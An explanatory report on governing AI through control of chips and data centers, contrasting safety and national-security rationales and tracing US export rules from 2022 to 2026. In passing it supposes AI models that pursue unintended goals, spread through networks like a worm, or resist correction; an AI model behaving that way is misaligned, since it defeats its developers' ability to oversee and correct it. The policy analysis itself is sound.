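# Safety and National-Security Reasons for Controlling AI Compute

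## What AI compute is and the two reasons given for controlling it

AI compute consists of the advanced chips and data centers used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Compute governance means using control over that hardware, or knowledge of who has it, to shape how people develop and use AI. The main controls in force are US export rules that restrict China's access to the best chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them.

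People defend controls on AI compute for two reasons. One is to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse, whoever the developer is. The other is to keep a rival state behind in AI. The two reasons often support the same policy, and many people hold both.

### Chips, clusters and chokepoints

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network requires similar work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the core of an AI workload is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which a GPU does in parallel, far more efficiently than an ordinary processor. Since 2017 Nvidia, the leading designer, has included circuits built specifically for multiplying matrices.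 The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock.

The numbers also have to reach those circuits in time, so the chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has an unusually wide connection to the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Memory therefore limits a chip's performance more and more often.

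Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick among AI chips, can do roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second at best. Suppose a run gets 40 percent of that out of it, which is a fair rule of thumb. Then:

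- one H100 would need about 40,000 years;
- finishing in nine months would take about 53,000 of them;
- finishing in three months would take about 160,000.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than nine months do not make economic sense, so nine months is a sensible limit. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in large data centers with very fast networks.

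These clusters have grown quickly. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, a leading run in 2016 used 800 GPUs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 H100s in 2024. The largest data center in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. Under the same assumptions as above, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks.

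But most AI compute goes to running finished models for their users, not to training (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The best-known labs don't have most of the compute, either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million. A control on chips therefore affects much more than the few training runs that people worry about most.

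Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though Google and Amazon also design AI chips. Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that in 2020 held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. HBM is another chokepoint, since SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, judged that cutting China off from HBM would be a devastating blow to its AI ambitions.

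A government that can stop one of these firms from selling to a customer can leave that customer without an equally good supplier, at least for some years. But the firms are based in several countries, so the United States needs either their governments' cooperation or legal power over the firms. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the cooperation so far to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to US alliance politics. Chokepoints can also weaken. By 2023 a Chinese manufacturer had produced a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones, and Sastry and colleagues note an argument that chipmakers could manage without ASML's best machines if they accepted a large loss of efficiency.

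Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to govern AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because big data centers draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models do much worse on most of these points, mainly because people can copy them.

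The four properties hold whatever the reason for wanting control. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recounts how Ben Buchanan, a scholar of national security, used largely the same facts to argue that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage over its rivals. It also offers a more bureaucratic explanation for the focus on compute: export-control agencies already use thresholds and shipment licenses, and both can be applied to chips.

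### The two rationales

The **safety rationale** is the case for controlling compute to reduce catastrophic accidents, loss of control or misuse, whoever the developer is. Sastry and colleagues describe how a model might help someone design a new pathogen, or might pursue goals its makers never intended and spread through computer networks like a worm. The second harm could happen inside the company that built the model, before any public release. Because the danger depends on what a model can do and how carefully people handle it, the controls would apply to all developers working above some level of capability or scale. The goal is to ensure that nobody trains or runs a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It may also include pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

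If China offered a mutual limit that each side could verify, someone who held only this rationale would want to accept. They might dispute where to set the limit or whether the checks were good enough, but a limit that binds both countries is close to what they wanted.

The **national-security rationale** for controlling compute is to keep a rival state behind militarily, economically or technologically. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes US actions as aiming to sustain the American lead in chips and AI, slow China's development of competitive capabilities, and counter China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial advances also serve the armed forces. Because the feared harm is a stronger rival, the controls are meant to restrain that rival's companies and agencies. Success depends on how much compute each country has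 relative to the other, so doubling or halving both countries' compute would leave the proportional American lead unchanged.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses this relative measure. The rule, which eased the controls on some chips, cites the need to maintain US "technological superiority". One of its conditions limits shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

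Someone who held only the national-security rationale would probably refuse China's offer if it set an equal limit on each country's total compute, because the United States would give up its lead. The case for refusing is less clear if the offer limited the size of single training runs, since the United States would still have more chips for running models and for everything else. Someone who expected China to catch up soon might also prefer a limit now to falling behind later. The national-security rationale therefore doesn't rule out agreement, but it makes agreement depend on who gains from the terms.

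Past US conduct is only limited evidence on this. Former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service say the United States used to reject Chinese efforts to bargain over export controls, but they were referring to exchanging controls for trade concessions or revenue, not to a limit on both sides. Belfield has proposed something closer to a mutual limit, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give China a path to looser controls if it provided verifiable assurances.

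The offer is partly hypothetical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most for verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping the agreement, are also the least mature. These include on-chip meters that count operations.

### The same training run in two labs

Suppose a US lab and a Chinese lab each plan a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They use the same methods, data and poor safeguards, and neither knows whether its finished model would help a terrorist or resist correction. Someone who accepted only the safety rationale would stop both runs, or delay them until the labs knew. Someone who accepted only the national-security rationale would stop the Chinese run and let the American one go ahead, perhaps with government help.

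The safety and national-security reasons would both fully support a policy of denial toward the Chinese lab, refusing it chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute. An outsider who saw only that refusal could not tell which reason lay behind it. Both reasons would also support one measure at the US lab, guarding its model against theft, because a stolen model could reach both careless people and a rival.

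If both labs instead had safeguards that independent testers found adequate, there would be no safety case for stopping either run. The national-security case against the Chinese run would remain, and might even be stronger, since a reliable model is more useful to an army than an unreliable one. Current US rules also distinguish by nationality. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Providing the same amount to an American company does not trigger that requirement, regardless of the company's safeguards.

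The safety rationale can also support favoring the US lab. If that lab is a year ahead, it can spend some months on testing without being overtaken, whereas two labs at about the same level will both be tempted to skip the tests. On this view, denying compute to the other lab gives the leader time for safety work. The argument holds only if denial produces a real lead and the leader uses some of it for safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when the leader gives up safety oversight to stay ahead, the benefits of the lead are temporary and the risks are permanent.

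### How an export license works

US export law covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the present authority over these goods to a 2018 statute with no expiry date. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations), an exporter first looks for the item on a control list, where advanced AI chips have their own entry. The exporter then checks a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a license for that entry. The end user or end use can also create a license requirement, even where the chart shows none. The location of the buyer's headquarters can matter too, and BIS guidance from May 2026 applies the requirement for advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China. The rules can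 also cover foreign goods made with US technology or equipment, which lets BIS control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If a license is necessary, the exporter applies and officials review the application under a stated policy. They may approve or refuse it under "case-by-case" review, but refusal is almost certain under a "presumption of denial", according to the law firm Fenwick. CSIS explains that what people call a ban on selling chips to China is usually a license requirement combined with a presumption of denial.

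In the example of the two labs, this procedure can stop the Chinese run but not the American one. A US company that buys chips and trains its model in the United States has not exported the chips, so it needs no export license for them. The American run is left alone both because export law doesn't cover it and because the people using that law chose to leave it alone.

Export controls could still serve the safety rationale if countries coordinated them internationally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that an international body set the terms of chip exports and that each country enforce them, much as states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export-control group, already do with shared control lists. Ramiah and colleagues favor export controls because they can stop a dangerous build-up of chips before it happens. But a country that makes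 its own chips would also need domestic rules.

### Three questions and the evidence on them

Does a policy designed to keep China behind also make an AI catastrophe less likely? Does it make a later US–China agreement on compute harder to reach? Does it change which countries, and which parts of the US government, hold power over compute?

Very different kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Policy documents record the purposes that officials were willing to state. A rule's design shows whom it can apply to, whatever its stated purpose. Studies of advocacy can establish who made which argument, though they can rarely prove that the argument changed a decision. Formal models of races show what follows from assumptions about the racers, and their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Measurements of chip supplies and of the compute gap (the ratio of US developers' available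 compute to Chinese developers') come closest to showing what the controls have done, but nobody can observe what would have happened in China without them. Evidence on the chances of agreement comes from diplomatic history, which has few close parallels, and from engineering studies of what devices could verify. Reactions abroad show how other governments interpret American motives, though they may misread them. The conduct of agencies, including who drafts the rules and who grants the licenses, is the most direct evidence on the question of power.

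## What early research papers said compute control was for

By early 2018, researchers were writing both about the misuse of AI and about the US–China contest over chips, and a few people went on to work on both. This doesn't fit well with the common account that compute governance began as a safety idea and that the US government later took it over for its rivalry with China. The two lines of work partly merged after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

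Denying computers to rivals is much older than either line of argument. In the 1970s, the United States adopted export controls on high-performance computers aimed at the Soviet Union, as *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) describes a more recent case, in which the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors in 2015 to research sites associated with Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. So if anyone captured anything, it was a set of arguments, since the government was already using export controls.

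### What the safety papers asked for

The first papers proposed much less than controlling compute. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported on a 2017 workshop in Oxford about deliberate harm, such as automated hacking, propaganda and drone-swarm attacks. It excluded accidents and races in which competing groups neglect safety.

Compute came up mainly as a question for further research. Researchers asked whether someone could monitor computing hardware the way inspectors already monitor chemical plants and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb). Brundage and colleagues thought a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources might show who was likely to have offensive and defensive capabilities, and would help if governments later wanted enforceable limits on how people used hardware. The researchers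 also suggested monitoring talent, code and data, and they worried that counting hardware might encourage a wasteful race to own the most.

Two years later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and another large group of coauthors thought that better measurement of compute would help outsiders check AI developers' promises, which they often can't do. For example, a large gap between the computing power a company has and the amount it reports using on a project might point an auditor to undisclosed work. The group recommended that at least one lab account in great detail for the compute used in a single project. It also wanted security features in AI chips, which might guarantee, for example, that a model never leaves a particular chip.

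Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) dealt with binding rules rather than voluntary claims. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce limits on large training runs at home and check each other's compliance with a future agreement. Belfield describes one such proposal, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and treats a late reply as a sign that the chip may be busy with an unreported run.

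The most ambitious list is in the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who named three things that governments could do with compute:

- **Visibility** means finding out who is developing what, for example by having cloud companies report large training runs.
- **Allocation** means steering compute toward beneficial projects, or changing the overall pace of AI progress.
- **Enforcement** means stopping forbidden work, for example with chips that can't link up into large clusters, or that won't start a risky run until several parties have signed off on it.

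Early research papers considered compute control as a way to prevent harms such as engineered pathogens, AI systems with unintended goals, and mass surveillance. They described their ideas for enforcement as highly speculative.

Over six years, the proposals went from counting chips to blocking training runs. Most would apply to a developer based on how it used its chips, regardless of its nationality.

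### China and the abuse of power in the safety papers

Hwang's paper is the hardest to reconcile with the capture story. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang as among the first to recognize how much compute matters for governing AI, and the paper's conclusion anticipates their argument that hardware is the easiest input to govern. But Hwang also devoted a whole part of the paper to US–China rivalry over chips. It covers China's 2014 plan to lead across the chip supply chain by 2030, with $100 billion to $150 billion of investment, and the US government's moves to block Chinese purchases of chip companies.

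Hwang reasoned that countries look for things they can deny their adversaries, and that chips are easier to withhold than research or software. He therefore expected countries to compete over computing power, and export controls to play "a significant role" in policy on AI hardware. He was mostly forecasting this, not recommending it. The harms he discussed were surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, so the paper is hardly about catastrophic risk.

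By the time Sastry and colleagues wrote, the forecast had come true. They described the October 2022 rules as an attempt to slow the technological progress, and especially the military progress, of America's adversaries. They included the rules among their examples of compute governance but said that this did not mean the rules were wise or effective. Among the costs, they listed:

- worse geopolitical tension;
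- a stronger incentive for China to build its own chip industry;
- the loss of harmless and useful applications;
- more power for the countries and companies that still had access to compute.

The early papers objected mainly to how compute was controlled. They argued that officials restrict whole countries and companies because there is no reliable way to see what a particular chip is doing. If chips carried renewable digital licenses, a regulator might be able to permit scientific work but block training runs above a certain size. The papers didn't object in principle to denying compute to particular actors, which they said might be a key way to prevent harm.

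The safety researchers also worried about who would hold this power. Some people at the 2017 workshop thought the concentration of power in a few AI providers was the biggest threat from AI, although Brundage and colleagues put it outside the scope of their report. Sastry and colleagues warned that governments could use control of compute to infringe civil liberties or entrench authoritarian rule, and that companies might sway regulators for their own benefit. Even a shared veto over training runs, which would restrain a reckless developer, would give every veto holder enormous power.

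The proposed remedies included exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and providing judicial review and whistleblower protection. These are sensible, but they mostly protect people in the regulating country and offer little to a foreign university that can't buy chips.

### The national-security papers

Three texts from 2020 and 2021 argued for keeping China behind, or at least dependent. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad* (2020) divided the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, and argued on that basis that compute gave the United States a durable advantage. According to *The LLM Mirage*, Buchanan thought people overrated data by comparison. In the same year, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and other democracies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. In 2021, the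 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The harms at issue were mainly a stronger Chinese military and the loss of America's technological lead.

People who shared the national-security rationale also disagreed about whether to deny China chips. The October 2022 rules restricted the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Sastry and colleagues cite the security analyst Paul Scharre's worry that this came too early, and that it would have been more prudent to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. A country that can still buy good foreign chips has less reason to build a whole industry of its own, and sellers can still cut it off later.

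### Shared authors and premises

The overlap in people goes back to the beginning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had 26 authors, including Flynn, Scharre and Haydn Belfield. Flynn was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on catastrophic risks, and his paper with Khan came two years later. Belfield later became a main author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues.

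The two lines of research also share a view of how AI develops. Sastry and colleagues organize their account around Buchanan's triad, and papers in both lines assume that more compute tends to produce more capable models.

The amount of compute may be a poor guide to danger. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* that small, specialized systems can have serious military effects, citing models that Ukraine's military runs on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a single Nvidia H200 chip. Sastry and colleagues concede part of this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 required. If a system of that size were dangerous, controls on the largest clusters would miss it, whether they were meant to address safety or rivalry.

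Flynn's case also shows that a paper may not reveal its writer's motives. He may have thought that a dependent China would make an AI catastrophe less likely. He may also have become more interested in the rivalry, or cared about both all along. Papers, like official documents, contain only declared aims, and someone writing for officials has good reason to lead with what officials already care about. Joint papers are even harder to interpret. The 19 people who wrote the 2024 paper said they differed significantly over which of its proposals would be desirable.

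Papers are even weaker evidence of whether research influenced policy. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a study of how to make AI models harder to misuse, mentions Flynn's recommendation that the United States consider export controls on AI chips, then says the government imposed such controls "following researchers' suggestions". The recommendation did come first, but officials could have reached the same conclusion without reading any of the research. Funding and staff links between safety groups and the government are more direct evidence on this question.

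### When the focus on China began

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, traces the US controls to two sources. One was compute governance, an idea that first became popular among researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The other was a fashion in Washington for "choke point technologies", which Triolo associates especially with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. He writes that in 2021 and 2022, an early concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general became a concern about China in particular, which was now seen as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might also gain a strategic advantage by being first to build AI with general, human-level abilities. The US then introduced the October 2022 controls.

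Triolo gives the chokepoint idea a separate origin, so his account is closer to two rationales merging than to one taking over the other. The dates only partly support this account. Hwang was writing about chips and US–China rivalry in 2018, Buchanan's paper and Khan and Flynn's both appeared in 2020, and the commission reported in March 2021, at the very start of the supposed shift. Triolo also credits the 2018 report on malicious use with highlighting compute as a key factor, which overstates the report's emphasis, since compute was one item on a list of research questions.

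The general concern with misuse continued after 2022. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of AI-written propaganda, considers export controls on chips alongside two measures that would apply to any organization: limits on the compute it could use for training, and disclosure rules for large projects. It also calls hardware controls a blunt instrument with far-reaching effects on other industries. *Self-Destructing Models* raises the problem that export controls do little about people who adapt a model someone else has already trained, or who work in countries the controls don't cover. Both papers treat a policy aimed at China as one possible tool against misuse by anyone. Shavit's paper and the one by Sastry and colleagues, which came later, are also about developers in general.

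Triolo could still be right about a smaller group. The people advising the US government in 2021 and 2022 may have changed their emphasis in meetings and unpublished memos. His best evidence is about individuals. He notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes, and by late 2024 favored limiting access to chips so that democracies would benefit from AI. Amodei's stated position did change, but it could have changed at any point in those seven years.

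### How the two lines merged

In papers up to 2021, the safety and national-security reasons for controlling AI compute are best described as parallel from the start, although they shared authors and ideas. In at least some later work, they are better described as merged.

For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, which could help both to enforce a policy against China and to reveal a dangerous training run by someone else. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, who both also worked on the 2024 paper, were among those who proposed this in 2023. According to Sastry and colleagues, the purpose was to close a possible loophole in the October 2022 rules, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips might rent them. President Biden's executive order on AI then included a version that covered foreign customers generally.

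Belfield's 2024 plan for a Secure Chips Agreement goes further. It would let a country import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. He presented this as a way to build on existing export controls. This is the opposite of the capture story, because a safety researcher is trying to give a safety purpose to a tool the government built for rivalry.

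The merger still affected the plan, though. Belfield also explored a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs, and he put agreements with adversaries in the last of its five phases. China could eventually benefit, but its rivals would combine their advantages first.

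## The purposes stated in US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

US officials gave several reasons for their chip rules between 2022 and 2026. At first they wrote mostly about China's military. Later they also wrote about America's technological lead, and in 2025 President Trump defended new chip sales to China partly by citing the money the sales would bring in. Some of the texts mention dangerous uses of AI, but mainly ones that a foreign adversary might attempt.

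### Sullivan's speech and the October 2022 rule

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan gave a speech on technology policy in Washington. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He thought this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Eighteen months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had asked for a lead of at least two generations, but Sullivan gave no number. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the October rules as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed in this speech.

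In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous military systems, and improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. It aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence and surveillance.

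Much of this is about nuclear weapons and only indirectly about AI. BIS cited a US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations, four of which it had already linked to supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear explosive work.

BIS justified applying controls with a military purpose to all of China by citing military-civil fusion, which it said made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military users. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, also explained the countrywide scope in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He wrote that despite the 2015 restrictions on processors for Chinese supercomputer centers, China's National University of Defense Technology got Intel's best chips through shell companies and kept building world-leading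 machines. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up on separating military buyers from commercial ones.

But Allen also thought that the policy went well beyond keeping chips from the army. He described four connected restrictions, which denied China:

- the best AI chips;
- the software for designing its own;
- the machines for manufacturing them;
- the components for building those machines.

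Allen called this "strangling with an intent to kill". The restrictions threatened to close a production line that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had recently opened. In his view, the United States had once tried only to stay two generations ahead of China and was now trying to push it below the level it had already reached.

Allen's reading fits Sullivan's speech better than it fits BIS's explanation. But Allen inferred the intent of the rules from their design, and BIS argued that every type of chip it targeted had significant military uses.

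The difference may also have a legal explanation. BIS's authority rests on national security and foreign policy, and international trade law makes an exception for a country's essential security interests but not for staying ahead of other countries. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December. Officials therefore had good reason to write about weapons, even if some of them cared just as much about staying ahead.

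### The October 2023 update

The 2022 rule applied to chips that were very fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the rule's criteria. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

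AI played a larger part in the reasoning this time. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that AI models trained on these chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also said that China hoped such models would help it overtake America and its allies militarily. A later BIS release described the targeted chips as "critical for military advantage".

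BIS also cited technological leadership, pointing to the 2018 export-control statute, under which national security requires the United States to maintain its lead in science, engineering and manufacturing. At this point, leadership was partly a reason to limit the controls. BIS said it had tried in 2022 not to undercut American companies or interfere unduly with trade. One member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, but it kept the controls. Two years later, much the same concern helped justify loosening them.

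### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier access for some countries than others. It also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models. BIS wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

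The AI diffusion framework came closest of all these measures to the safety rationale. Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion, and pact to share info* reports that the press release described a threat from "malicious actors", a term that could include a terrorist group as well as China, and pointed specifically to the development of chemical or biological weapons. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that foreign buyers could get the best models and large clusters of chips if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations".

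These measures were mostly meant to protect data centers, chips and weights from theft or diversion, and had much less to do with whether a model was safe to train or run. The rule might have kept a foreign thief from getting a dangerous model, but it would have done little about an accident in the lab that built it. The control on weights also didn't cover models whose developers had already published their weights, which a malicious actor can download.

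The White House also had a commercial aim. It wrote in its fact sheet on the rule that it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails".

The rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US allies as background. BIS formally rescinded the rule, including its control on model weights, in November 2026.

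### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025, the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Officials told Nvidia directly instead of first publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, officials cited the risk that the chips would be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The H20 does about 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but its memory is faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

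The government reversed its position three months later, in July, when Nvidia said officials had assured it of licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for the licenses.

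Since April, officials had changed how much importance they gave to market share and the trade talks. The chip was the same, and so was the risk of a Chinese supercomputer, unless officials had learned something they didn't disclose.

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The United States would receive 25 percent of the sales revenue. He promised conditions to protect national security and said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

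BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips at about the H200's level or below. It gave a different reason from Trump's, calling the change necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and did not list revenue among its purposes.

The money came through a separate measure, a 25 percent import tariff that Trump imposed on a narrow group of advanced chips the day before the rule took effect. Many uses inside the United States are exempt. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, so they pass through American customs on the way. Collecting the money as a tariff avoids a legal problem, because the 2018 statute forbids charging a fee for considering an export license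 application.

Case-by-case review is also limited by route: it is available only for exports from the United States to customers in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a company ships the same chip to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data center in Europe. Officials probably also wanted to inspect the chips, prevent diversion and collect the tariff, because a Chinese developer could train the same model on an H200 whichever route it took.

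### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad that they would have needed a license to import. BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for data centers that provide companies from China or certain other countries with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed used in US export rules. Data centers that already rent out that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for five countries with a higher risk of diversion and makes it harder for chip designers with links to China to have advanced chips manufactured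 abroad.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) follows an executive order in calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. BIS wanted to prevent companies from countries of concern from using US chips "to train advanced SI models". It warned that such models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and could support cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it said do not pose the same threat.

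Safety researchers worry about several of these dangers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the new restrictions to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and bioweapon design. Officials may well have had that concern, but the new requirement wouldn't apply to an equally dangerous project by an American company.

The commercial aim also remained. In its press release, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate purposes. The administration was trying to spread American computing worldwide while controlling how much of it Chinese companies could rent.

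### The stated purposes compared

The main reasons that officials gave in announcements, summaries and introductions were as follows:

| Measure | Effect on access to chips | Main purposes stated | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control, whoever the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Tightened | Military use; weapons of mass destruction; surveillance | No |
| October 2023 update | Tightened | Military use; weapons of mass destruction; surveillance; technological lead | No |
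| January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule | Would have tightened; never enforced | Weapons of mass destruction; misuse by "malicious actors"; market share | Partly: misuse, mainly by foreign actors |
| April 2025 H20 restriction | Tightened | Use in Chinese supercomputers, a concern that earlier rules tied to military use | No |
| July 2025 H20 reversal | Loosened | Market share; trade bargaining; later also revenue | No |
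| December 2025 H200 decision | Loosened | Revenue; American jobs and manufacturing | No |
| January 2026 licensing rule | Loosened | Technological lead | No |
| November 2026 rule | Tightened | Military and intelligence use; weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and disinformation | Partly: misuse, but only by companies from listed countries |

The official case for the controls therefore includes catastrophic misuse, but loss of control is not among the main reasons given for any of them. The rules are long (the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule is more than 48,000 words), so officials could mention a risk without relying on it. But a reason that drove a policy would normally appear near the front, unless officials preferred not to state it.

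The table also doesn't show how much weight each reason had. BIS used technological leadership to explain both strict controls and looser ones, so the phrase alone is a poor guide to what officials will do.

### Cutting China off or keeping it dependent

The reversals make more sense as the result of a disagreement about how to stay ahead of China. One camp wants to deny China advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, objected to resuming H20 sales because he thought the sales would strengthen China's AI industry and military. The other camp wants China to keep buying American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent over four years.

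The argument for keeping Chinese companies dependent on US chips rests largely on software. Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, a set of programming tools that developers have used for years, and a company that switches to another chip has to rebuild much of what CUDA provides free. Critics of the first restrictions in September 2022 argued that Chinese chip designers had struggled because they had too few customers. They said a ban would give those designers Nvidia's customers, which would bring them the money and experience to improve.

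Allen accepted that this reasoning was sound, but replied that the October rule also restricted the design software and manufacturing equipment that Chinese competitors needed, so more customers wouldn't be enough. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well the equipment controls work. If they keep Chinese production low for many years, a ban on chips hurts China a lot and helps its industry relatively little. Otherwise, the ban may speed up the growth of a competitor that the United States can't control.

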